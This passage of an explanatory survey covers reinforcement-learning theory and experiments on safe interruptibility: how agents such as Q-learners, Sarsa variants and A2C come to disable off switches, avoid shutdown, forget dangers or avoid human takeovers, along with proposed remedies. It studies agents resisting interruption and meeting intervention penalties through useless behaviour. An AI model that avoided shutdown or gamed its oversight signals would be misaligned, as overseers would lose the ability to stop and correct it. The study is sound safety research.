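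### The successor representation: stored predictions of future states

The successor representation stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in future and keeps this separate from the rewards it expects there. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(Sₜ = s′) | S₀ = s]

where 1(Sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn these entries with a temporal-difference update in which visits take the place of rewards. To get a value, it multiplies each expected number of visits by the current reward in that state and adds up the results:

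V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The trained agent goes on at S1 and S2 and leaves at S3, so from S1 it expects 1 visit to S1, 0.9 to S2 and 0.81 to S3. The only reward on this route is −1 for leaving at S3, which gives S1 a value of −0.81. When the agent tries the blocked exit and loses 10, it changes the reward for S3 to −10. Going on from S1 is now worth 0.81 × (−10) = −8.1, without updating the stored visits. The agent leaves at S1 in run 2, after one penalty.

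The agent does better than the planner here partly by luck. It relies on stored visits in which it always went on at S2, so it never considers the exit there. If the exit at S3 were the only one blocked, the best choice from S1 would be to go on to S2 and leave there, which is worth −0.9. The agent would instead leave at S1 for −1.

Russek and colleagues showed these strengths and weaknesses in mazes. In one test, an agent explored a maze without rewards, then was placed at one spot and rewarded there. When it returned to the start, it took the shortest path to the reward. In another, it learned a route and then discovered a new barrier after being placed next to it. The discovery changed the stored visits only for the state beside the barrier, so from the start the agent would still have walked up to the barrier instead of taking a detour. It also failed when a larger reward appeared in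 a part of the maze that it had learned to turn away from.

An agent can recalculate the expected visits from a one-step model before every decision. This solves the detour but not the last test, because the calculation still assumes the agent will make its old choices. Russek and colleagues' agent passed all three tests by replaying past steps between decisions and updating the expected visits as if it had chosen the best action each time. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) reports that a probabilistic version adapts partly to changed routes even without replay. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that people also adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

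Acting takes little computation because each value needs only one weighted sum. Storage grows with the square of the number of places, so a maze with 1,000 places needs a million expected visit counts, compared with 1,000 state values.

### Storing a plan as a policy

An engineer can also run a planner in advance, record the action it chooses in many situations, and train a policy to reproduce those actions. The policy can then act without searching. In the three-state task, the stored policy would be "go on at S1, go on at S2, leave at S3". Unlike the Q-learner, this policy does not learn from its penalties, so if the exits at S2 and S3 closed, it would take a penalty of 10 on every run until someone reran the planner and replaced the policy.

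*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, preprint, September 2026) describes a more elaborate way of doing this. The method first fits a model to recorded data, trains a policy by simulating its results in that model, and then freezes both. The next stage starts at the last decision and works back to the first. At each decision, it takes a sample of situations and simulates how a small change to the current action would affect the total cost if the already corrected policy made all later decisions. The method keeps a corrected action if its total cost is lower in a separate set of simulations. A regression then extends these corrections to situations outside the sample.

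The result depends on predicted consequences, but the controller does not predict them again when it acts. It only updates its estimate of the current state and evaluates the stored policy. In a simulated task in which thrusters move an object through wind, each evaluation took 5 to 6 microseconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds per action for a planner that also accounted for how its later actions would respond to new observations. Huh warns against reading this as a speed-up of the algorithm itself, because the programs and hardware differed, and the times exclude updating the state estimate.

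In the thruster task, the stored policy's total cost differed from the planner's by 0.13% to 0.53%. In a simulated robot arm task, the planner's cost was 5.8% lower. Constructing the arm's policy this way took about 9 seconds, while recording a planner's actions and training a policy to copy them took 83 seconds. With the more flexible of two kinds of stored policy, the two resulting policies differed in cost by less than 0.2%. All the tasks were small, with 12 to 16 decisions per run, and the method needs many more simulations as runs get longer.

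Such a policy can respond immediately to changes the model already represents. In the thruster task, the controller estimates the wind as it goes, so the policy has stored responses to different winds, much as the Q-learner can have separate entries for a lamp that is on or off. A change the model does not represent, such as a broken thruster, would require a new model and a new policy.

### What planning costs

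A planner that works out each choice as it goes has to compute before every action, even if the environment keeps changing in the meantime. With two possible actions at each step, looking 20 steps ahead involves more than a million sequences. Value iteration avoids listing them by calculating the value of each state once per pass, but most real tasks have too many states to go through them all. Practical planners therefore look only a limited distance ahead, consider only some of the actions, or use stored values for what lies beyond the end of the search.

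These shortcuts can remove what makes planning useful. In one of Huh's tasks, a simulated spacecraft had to dock and could use power to measure its position more accurately. A planner that fixed all its future thrusts in advance gave no value to better measurements, since none of those thrusts could respond to them. It never used power for them, even though it planned again after every step, and it docked successfully in about 36% of runs, compared with about 83% for the stored policy.

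Errors in the model also accumulate over a long prediction. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts all 20 steps of a sequence correctly only 36% of the time. A planner also tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates, because it picks the action with the best predicted result. If its model of the corridor leaves out the barrier, the planner goes on from S3, loses 10 and can then correct the model.

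An error in the other direction may last much longer. Suppose someone tells the planner that the exits at S2 and S3 are blocked when they are open. It will leave at S1 for −1 on every run, instead of going on to S3 for a discounted −0.81, so it will never visit the other two exits and discover that they are open. The trained Q-learner cannot use the report, so it keeps leaving at S3.

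## Theorems and small simulations: when an interruption becomes something to avoid

An agent can learn to avoid an interruption that carries no penalty. Whether it does depends on how the interruption is recorded in the training data and on which action's value in the next state the learning algorithm uses for its update.

### The end of a run or a cut in the data

Suppose a robot earns 1 point on every step and its task never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, each state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Someone then stops the robot, without any penalty. To update the value of the state just before the stop, the learner needs a value for the state in which the robot stopped.

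Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 at each step and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9, so each state in an endless run is worth 10. If the data mark a stop as the end of the run, the learner counts the value of what follows as 0, and the value of the state before the stop moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. If the stop happens every time, the value of the state one step earlier moves towards 1.9, and the value of the state two steps earlier towards 2.71. If the data mark the stop only as a break in the recording, the learner uses the stored value of 10 for what follows. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so nothing changes.

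The loss in the first case can be large enough to change what the robot does. Three steps before the stop, a detour that earns nothing for 12 steps and then lets the robot keep working is worth 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82. This is more than 2.71, so the robot would take the detour.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) recommends the second treatment, marking the interruption as a cut, when a time limit exists only for convenience in training and the task would otherwise continue. After a permanent shutdown, however, the robot receives no more reward, so marking the shutdown as a cut makes the value estimates too high. Operators may still want to mark it this way, because doing so removes the robot's reason to avoid the shutdown.

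### Safe interruptibility

In a takeover, the run continues while someone else chooses the actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard that Orseau and Armstrong set for this case. An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns while people interrupt it would, in the long run, collect as much reward as possible without further interruptions. The agent only has to learn the same task it would have learned without takeovers. It does not have to choose to obey, since the takeover replaces its action.

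The operators want takeovers to succeed almost every time, but an agent that never gets to try its own actions can't learn the task. The upper limit on the probability of a takeover, θ, therefore has to approach 1 slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one schedule is slow enough: θ is 1 − c′/log t at step t, and the agent tries a random action with probability c/log t. If both constants are 1, then after a million steps a takeover succeeds 93% of the time, and the agent explores on 7% of the steps it controls. Even if the operator tries to interrupt every step, the agent still takes a random action of its own on about 0.5% of steps. This share keeps shrinking, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying every action.

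Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, whereas ordinary Sarsa is not. They also described a modified version of Sarsa that is safely interruptible.

These results are for a single learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, which earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, but is afraid to brake when the second car is right behind. The second car can therefore gain by following too closely and preventing the slowdowns. Using Q-learning in each car separately would not solve the problem, because the front car's braking is part of the second car's environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners can meet an adapted version of the standard if they can detect interruptions and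 discard the affected data.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any situation in which the agent's policy chooses one action and the environment receives another. They add one element to the usual description of a task:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any modification, it equals π(a|s). A takeover, a damaged motor, or a filter that blocks certain actions changes it. Because the formula depends on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

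The three-state task shows how this affects learning. Suppose a remote operator overrides half of the agent's attempts to leave at S3 and makes it go on, which incurs a penalty of 10. The exit at S2 always works. If we ignore the agent's own random exploration, four kinds of learner estimate the value of going on from S2 as follows.

| Learner | What it takes from S3 | Going on from S2 |
|---|---|---|
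| Q-learning | the highest stored value | −0.9 |
| virtual Sarsa | the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | −0.9 |
| empirical Sarsa | the value of the action actually executed | −4.95 |
| evolution strategies | nothing, since they compare whole policies by total reward | −4.95 |

When the operator overrides the agent at S3, the data record that the agent went on and lost 10. Going on at S3 already has a value of −10, so the override changes neither that value nor the value of leaving, which is −1. Q-learning uses the higher of the two to calculate the value of going on at S2, which is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. This is higher than the value of leaving at S2, which is −1, so the agent keeps going to S3, where it loses 5.5 on average.

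Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa applied to the executed actions. At S3, the next action in its data is leaving half the time and going on the other half, so it values arrival at S3 at −5.5 and going on from S2 at −4.95. Its agent leaves at S2, before the operator can intervene. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, only for the update. That policy always leaves at S3, so virtual Sarsa values going on from S2 at −0.9, the same as Q-learning.

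This result also depends on which action the data record. If they listed the action the agent had chosen, half of the attempts to leave at S3 would appear to bring a penalty of 10. Leaving there would then have a value of −5.5, and Q-learning would also avoid S3.

Langlois and Everitt describe each learner by the objective it satisfies at the end of training. For Q-learning, this is Bellman optimality, where every action value equals the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Virtual and empirical Sarsa satisfy two versions of a policy-value objective. The virtual version uses the actions the agent chose, and the empirical version uses the actions that were executed. Evolution strategies, which try many slightly different policies and favour the ones that earn the most, maximise total reward directly. In an ordinary task, all four objectives lead to the same best policy.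 When something modifies the actions, the objectives of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa still lead to the best policy for the unmodified task, so these agents have no incentive to avoid the modification.

Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies both avoid S3 in this example, but they differ when an agent could get round a modification by choosing a different action in the modified state. Suppose the controls at S3 are swapped, so that choosing to leave makes the agent go on and choosing to go on makes it leave. An agent trained with evolution strategies would learn to choose to go on at S3, and so would leave, losing only 1. Empirical Sarsa stores values by executed action, so its agent would keep choosing to leave at S3 and losing 10. That agent would still learn to leave at S2, because empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications in later steps but not in the current one.

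A small experiment by Langlois and Everitt had the same feature. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made less likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa settled on the first action and earned −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies gave that action a 2% probability and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts a policy directly, earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for later work, so their results don't cover every algorithm in common use. In another small task, the supervisor's decision depended on how the agent acted in a simulation, and the algorithms again behaved differently from one another.

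The proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa require every action to be executed in every state again and again. The agent's random exploration cannot guarantee this, because the modification may replace a particular action every time the agent chooses it. Empirical Sarsa's objective also sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a task in which an override occurs only if the agent always chooses a certain action. That action looks best until the agent always chooses it, and then the override makes it look worse than another.

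### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues' grid task, in which one cell holds the agent half the time, also contains a button. Stepping on the button disables that cell but makes the route to the goal longer. If the cell holds the agent, the agent finishes the run with about −100 points, since it loses 1 point per step for up to 100 steps. Pressing the button therefore earns the most reward, but the designers wanted the agent to take the direct route and accept the risk of being stopped.

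Two neural-network learners were each trained for a million steps from 20 random starting points, and the worst quarter of the runs was left out. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's indifference depended on a small change to the program. When an agent in the cell tries to move left, the environment replaces "left" with "up", which only makes the agent bump into a wall. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow to learn from "up", the action executed, instead of "left", the action it chose. Moving left then keeps its high value, since the agent gets closer to the goal whenever that move is executed. If the data had recorded that the agent moved left and stayed where it was, the value of moving left would have fallen, and the loss could have spread back to the states before the cell.

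In the second task, the agent has to reach a gold coin worth 50 points. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but it then moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers wanted the agent to avoid the flask. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning values the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk round the flask.

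They also restricted Rainbow to single-step updates. With updates that summed rewards over three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, even though it was still nominally a form of Q-learning. A three-step sum includes rewards that follow from the random moves, so the earlier value estimates reflect the reward lost by drinking. The same would apply to takeovers, so a system labelled "Q-learning" may or may not learn to avoid them.

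Langlois and Everitt repeated both tasks with learners that store their values in a table, and with evolution strategies. They made the whisky grid smaller and biased the random moves away from the gold, because getting drunk in a small grid would otherwise have hindered the learner too little. They trained each learner at least ten times, for at least 10 million steps each time, and checked which way the trained policy went at its first real choice.

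Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch results were less steady than the rest, with individual runs switching between the two routes during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate of 0.1. They fixed the rate because, with a shrinking one, the low value of being held permanently took extremely long to spread back to earlier states.

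An agent's behavior in both tasks depends on whether its update uses the next action chosen by its own policy or the one the environment executed. Leike and colleagues had attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy because its updates follow the agent's own policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning in both tasks.

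None of the four learners did what the designers wanted in both tasks. A learner that ignores changes to its actions does so whether an operator or a drink causes them. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the desired behavior in both tasks from Q-learning by recording actions differently in each. The data should contain the executed action in the off-switch task and the chosen action in the whisky task, so that the random moves after drinking look like a property of the environment and the flask loses value. This requires the designer to know in advance which changes the agent should take into account. It also doesn't work if the change depends on more than the agent's choice in the current state, as when a supervisor inspects the whole policy.

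### Newer tests in small grids

A more recent experiment produced the opposite results. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, rebuilt the off-switch and whisky tasks and trained Q-learners on the ordinary reward. In 47 of 50 runs, the trained agent pressed the button that disables interruptions. In the whisky task, the trained agent reached the gold without touching the flask in 27 of 50 runs, and in the rest it did so after longer training.

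The most likely reason is that the rebuilt tasks treat the interruption and the drunkenness as part of the environment. Bacchiani describes each task by the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, without a separate step in which something replaces the action. The agent's attempt to move on from the cell would then fail half the time, like an unreliable exit in the three-state task, and Q-learning would take these failures into account. Bacchiani does not make the comparison with Langlois and Everitt, but this treatment would explain why the results of both tasks changed.

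Bacchiani also trained agents with a reward for satisfying the rule "reach the goal and never press the button". The agents then left the button alone in all 50 runs. They satisfied the rule half the time, which is the most any agent can achieve when the cell stops it half the time.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to remove the incentive by changing the reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for going straight to a target and refusing a shutdown request, 5 for going straight and accepting the request, and 8 for taking a detour to disable the requests. An ordinary agent goes straight and refuses. If its designers take away the option to refuse, it takes the detour, because 8 is more than 5. If they instead offer it a large enough reward for shutting down, it tries to trigger a request.

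Hudson's method keeps the option to refuse, but it rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going straight earns 10 for refusing and slightly more than 10 for accepting, while the detour earns about 8 either way, so the agent goes straight and accepts. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so what it loses in a shutdown cannot affect its earlier choices. Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal, provided that the agent can refuse without losing anything and that it loses at least a little by preventing a shutdown in any other way.

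To test the method, Hudson built a grid with two kinds of shutdown cell, one for authorised requests and one for unauthorised ones, each with its own button. The agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised kind. Agents trained with the new reward usually did so. Standard actor-critic agents almost never did, and neither did agents given a small or large bonus for shutdowns or agents that had to accept every authorised request. However, an agent fails this test whether it disables both cells or neither, so the low scores don't show how often the standard agents avoided an authorised shutdown.

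Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which an agent collects coins in a grid and can press a button that postpones its shutdown. Their reward trains it to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as it can in either. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible at both. Thorstad objects that this indifference can greatly reduce the number of coins an agent collects. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 2, the agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, and the loss grows without limit as the long run yields more.

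### Would avoidance carry over to new settings?

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state many times, so they do not predict what a trained agent will do when it meets an off switch in a new situation.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that in certain new situations such an agent would probably avoid shutdown. As Thorstad presents their argument, training leaves the agent pursuing some reward function that leads to the right behaviour in all the states it visited. Many reward functions would lead to that behaviour, because they can assign any rewards to the states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

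Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or move on to other unvisited states, including one it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the recurring state produces another reward function. Under this new function, shutdown is no longer the best choice if the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. Both functions fit the training equally well, so they are equally likely. With more recurring states, more of these swaps are possible, and a smaller share of reward functions favours shutdown.

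Suppose the agent can stay forever in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and nothing in training favours any of them. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown in 90% of cases, even though nobody has ever interrupted it. This would be a different cause of avoidance from the spread of a loss to earlier states.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, because it implies that training has no influence on behaviour in new states, however similar they are to familiar ones. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake just because it has never seen one before. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown requests may recognise a new request and accept it too. Thorstad points to research on current AI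 models, which learn general features of situations and use them in cases that were not in their training.

The objection is strong against the argument as a general prediction, but how strong depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. In a lookup table, training leaves the entries for unvisited states unchanged. Even then, the agent's behaviour in those states would follow from the table's starting values, not from a randomly chosen reward function. A neural network carries its training over to new states, but whether it gives them sensible values depends on which features it has learned.

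Small networks can generalize poorly. In another task by Leike and colleagues, A2C and Rainbow learned to cross a grid without falling into lava. When the edge of the lava moved by one cell, their average scores were −78.5 and −72.5, and some agents ran straight into it. They had trained on a single layout, so they had little chance to learn what lava looks like in general. An agent that has encountered only one off switch could also generalize poorly, but the lava result doesn't show whether it would avoid a new switch or ignore it.

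Krakovna and Kramar do not claim that situations like the one in their proof are common. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make AI systems safer.

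## Experiments with neural networks, robots and language-model agents

### How a network forgets a danger

An agent that avoids a penalty stops collecting data about it. If the agent stores its value estimates in a neural network, further training on safe states can overwrite what it learned about the dangerous ones, and it may return to them.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are Q-learners with a neural network in place of the table. In their Adventure Seeker task, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each action moves it 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is larger higher on the hill. But a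 player who goes above 1 or below 0 falls off, which ends the run. The simple solution is to go right below a certain height and left above it.

The DQN quickly learned a good policy and stayed away from the edge. But with further training it started always moving right, and the player fell off again. Cart-Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task, gave a similar result. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

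Even with a larger penalty, a DQN can forget to avoid a danger, because it trains on past steps from a replay buffer in which new steps usually replace old ones. Once the steps that led to a fall have left the buffer, updates no longer lower the value of those actions. Keeping every step only delays the forgetting. If 500 of the first 10,000 steps are dangerous, they make up 5% of the training data, but after 10 million steps without another accident they make up 0.005%.

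### A second network that remembers

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a separate network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state leads to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the run in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer, labelled 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Because catastrophes are rare, the agent can keep every danger state, so these states still make up half of the training data however long it goes without an accident.

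The target for the Q-learner then becomes

R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − λF(S′)

where F(S′) is the fear model's output for the next state, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, while the player could earn at most 1 per step. Entering a state with an estimated danger of 0.1 therefore brought a penalty of 4. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs.

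The fear model explicitly predicts a future event, but the agent uses this prediction only to compute its training targets. When it acts, it just compares action values.

The fear radius was 5 steps in Adventure Seeker, where the player can get out of danger in a few moves. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a probability above zero only for the last 5 steps before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, which also reflected milder danger. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20 steps for this task.

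A warning that comes too late, when either push leads to a fall, doesn't help the agent choose, because the penalty lowers the value of both pushes. The lower values could still spread to earlier states, but only if the agent trains on steps into states where a fall is unavoidable, and a successful agent no longer takes those steps. With a wider radius, part of the penalty falls on states that the agent still passes through, so it keeps training on the penalty. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the catastrophic states more often without a fear model, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

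Lipton and colleagues had mixed results on three Atari games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they learned to score, while the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand runs. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, they scored higher but lost lives about as often as the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile for these agents. The fear factor in the Atari games was only 0.5.

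Intrinsic fear can also keep an agent away from places where it ought to go. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this loses when rewards are between 0 and 1, assuming that the fear model is accurate and the agent finds the best policy for the altered reward. If the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the agent loses at most λε in average reward per step, where λ is the fear factor. With ε at 1%, the limit is 0.005 for a fear factor of 0.5, but 0.4, or 40% of the maximum reward, for a fear factor of 40.

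Lipton and colleagues first reported this work in 2016, using networks with a single hidden layer for the two simple tasks. The results show that forgetting can undo avoidance, but they don't show how often this happens in current systems. Some newer systems also keep rare experience in a separate buffer, as the fear model does, but they store good actions instead of dangers. One is HIL-SERL, a training system for robot arms in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how HIL-SERL copies the person's corrections into a buffer of demonstrations and mixes these with the robot's own experience during training.

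A network can also lose a skill for reasons other than a lack of data about failures. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) continued to train a network that could already control a simulated running robot. With no new reward, the network should have stayed as it was, but its performance collapsed. They suspect that the training formula caused this by favouring extreme actions. A different approximation of the original policy kept performance much more stable.

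### Human takeovers as penalties

A person who supervises a robot can also penalize it by taking over. Many training methods instead treat the takeover as a demonstration and teach the robot to copy what the person did. This works badly if the correction comes late. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies this learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

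In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) penalize a robot when a person takes over. The robot receives −1 for the step just before the intervention and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. The person may control the robot for a few steps and then hand it back, and all of these steps go into the training data. An off-policy actor-critic algorithm then searches for a policy that leads to as few interventions as possible.

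The penalty falls on a single step, so the robot has to learn the earlier warning signs by value propagation. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that always leads to an intervention three steps later gets a value of −0.81 if no further interventions follow. The robot can therefore learn to choose a different action before the point where the person used to step in.

The person doesn't have to be good at the task, but their decision to intervene has to reflect how well the robot is doing. Luo and colleagues simulated a supervisor who intervenes about 95% of the time when the robot's action is worse than the supervisor's own by more than a set margin. They compared the actions using a separate value function, so the supervisor can recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to correct it. For comparison, they tested a supervisor who intervenes at random.

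The experiments compared RLIF with several versions of DAgger, a method that learns by imitating an expert's corrections. They used simulated walking and hopping robots, a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, and a real robot arm that a person could take over with a 3D mouse. On average, RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best version of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the expert was worse. This supports using interventions as penalties, but it does not show how far in advance the robots learned to avoid trouble.

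Luo and colleagues contrast RLIF, which is model-free, with a robot navigation system that Kahn and colleagues described in 2020. That system trains a model to predict where a user will halt the robot, and then steers away from those places.

Which step receives the penalty can matter. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, train a simulated car to turn left across traffic or follow other cars through a traffic jam. They penalise only the first step of a human takeover, because the person is responsible for what happens afterwards. The car loses 10 points for a takeover, as much as for a collision, and also receives rewards for the driving task.

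RLIF penalises the robot's last action before the takeover, whereas Wu and colleagues penalise the person's first action. If their learner stored its values in a lookup table, that penalty might never reach the car's earlier choices, because the learner values each state by the action it would choose itself. Their system uses a neural network, which can help carry the penalty back because it tends to give similar values to similar actions. The car also learns to imitate the person, which can help by bringing its own choice closer to the penalised one.

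A robot can need fewer human interventions without having learned to avoid them. Lin and colleagues tested a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Their new system had a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and a higher average success rate, about 90% compared with 84%. But two automatic controllers could now step in where a person would have. The robot relied on them less as training went on, which is better evidence that the policy itself had improved.

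### A policy that is never interrupted

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved that under certain conditions the best policy for an agent with penalised interventions is one that never triggers them. In their method, SAILR, an automatic supervisor checks each action before the agent carries it out. The supervisor has a backup policy, such as braking, and it takes over when the agent's proposed action would be too much riskier than the backup:

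risk(s, a) − risk(s, backup) > η

Suppose the backup policy has a 5% risk of ending in an unsafe state, the proposed action has a 30% risk, and the threshold η is 10%. The difference of 25 percentage points exceeds the threshold, so the supervisor takes over. In the agent's training data, the run ends there with a reward of −1, so the agent never learns from what the backup policy does next.

The proof requires a negative reward for being overridden, and it requires the supervisor to allow at least one action in every state where it would override another. Task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and unsafe states give no reward. An agent that always chooses an allowed action therefore never ends up with less than 0, whereas an overridden action is worth −1. So the best policy never chooses an overridden action in any state it reaches, and the same would be true with a penalty of only 0.01.

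The result can fail if the supervisor overrides every action in some state. For example, one route might earn 1 point on each of two steps and then lead to such a state, where the override carries a penalty of 1, while the only other route earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first route is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, so the agent takes it despite the override. A penalty of 3 would deter the agent here, but no fixed penalty is large enough for every task.

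A supervisor who waits until a collision is unavoidable penalizes the agent after the action that caused it, so the agent has to learn the connection by passing values back over many steps. Wagener and colleagues' rule avoids this by comparing the risk of each action with that of the backup. Once a collision is unavoidable, the backup is just as risky as the other actions, so the supervisor does not step in. It intervenes earlier, at the action that increases the risk, and the penalty falls directly on that action.

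In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues trained simulated two-legged robots to run forward as fast as possible while keeping part of their bodies within a range of heights. One supervisor predicted the height only one action ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the trained robots were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think this was probably because it sometimes left the robot with no allowed action. Another supervisor planned several steps ahead, and the robots trained with it remained safe after it was removed. The supervisor did the planning during training, and the robots learned their policies through an ordinary model-free algorithm.

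In the other task, a simulated robot had to follow a circle at high speed without leaving a smaller area. Agents trained with SAILR earned more reward and were safer than agents trained with three comparison methods. Across the two tasks, the SAILR agents committed far fewer violations during training.

A supervisor that is too cautious can teach an agent to avoid useful actions. Wagener and colleagues prove that the agent's loss compared with any other policy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the supervisor would have interrupted that policy, where γ is the discount factor. The second is whatever the agent loses by not learning its own task perfectly. If γ is 0.9, the maximum possible total reward is 10, and the first term is 0.2 when the interruption probability is 1% and 4 when it is 20%.

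The theorem is about the best policy for the task with penalties. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find that policy, or keep avoiding interventions in situations missing from its training.

### Why avoiding interventions is not enough

A policy that is never interrupted may still be useless. If a delivery robot's only signal is a penalty each time someone stops it, the robot could avoid all penalties by staying at its charging station.

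Pronovost and colleagues analyse this problem by looking at how often an agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies, written d, describe its behaviour as a whole. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action a in state s, the intervention rate is the average of φ over everything the agent does:

I(d) = E[φ(s, a)]

The sets of frequencies that an agent could produce together form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the behaviours with the lowest rate form a face of this shape. The face may be a single corner, where only one behaviour minimises interventions, or a large side that contains many such behaviours.

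An action can be excluded from this face even if the supervisor never intervenes when the agent takes it. Suppose the robot's corridor is too narrow to turn round in, and a person always stops the robot at the barrier. Nobody intervenes when the robot goes straight on at the junction, so φ is 0 for that action. But every route from there leads to the barrier, so a behaviour without interventions can never include going straight on.

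Pronovost and colleagues prove this for any task in which the agent can avoid all interventions. If an intervention is unavoidable from some state, an agent that avoids all interventions can never visit that state, so it can never take an action that might lead there. A learner can come to avoid such actions through value propagation, without knowing why a harmless-looking action leads to an intervention.

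How much the interventions reveal about the task depends on when the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best policy, the agent can avoid interventions only by following that policy. But many policies, including bad ones, avoid interventions if the supervisor only blocks one action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure this by the largest difference in true reward between any two behaviours that avoid interventions. A small difference means that avoiding interventions is enough to do the task well.

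RLIF does not distinguish between these behaviours by how well they perform the task. Pronovost and colleagues show that, once interventions have ruled out some actions, RLIF acts as if all the remaining ones had zero reward and favours varied actions.

In a simulated lunar lander task, the supervisor intervened when the craft came down too fast near the ground. An agent could avoid intervention by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. Agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, and their behaviour varied a lot between training runs. In another task, RLIF made a running robot bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

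### Keeping the original policy

The remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task, for example because it learned from demonstrations. It then balances two aims, avoiding interventions and staying close to the original policy. At each step, the agent loses

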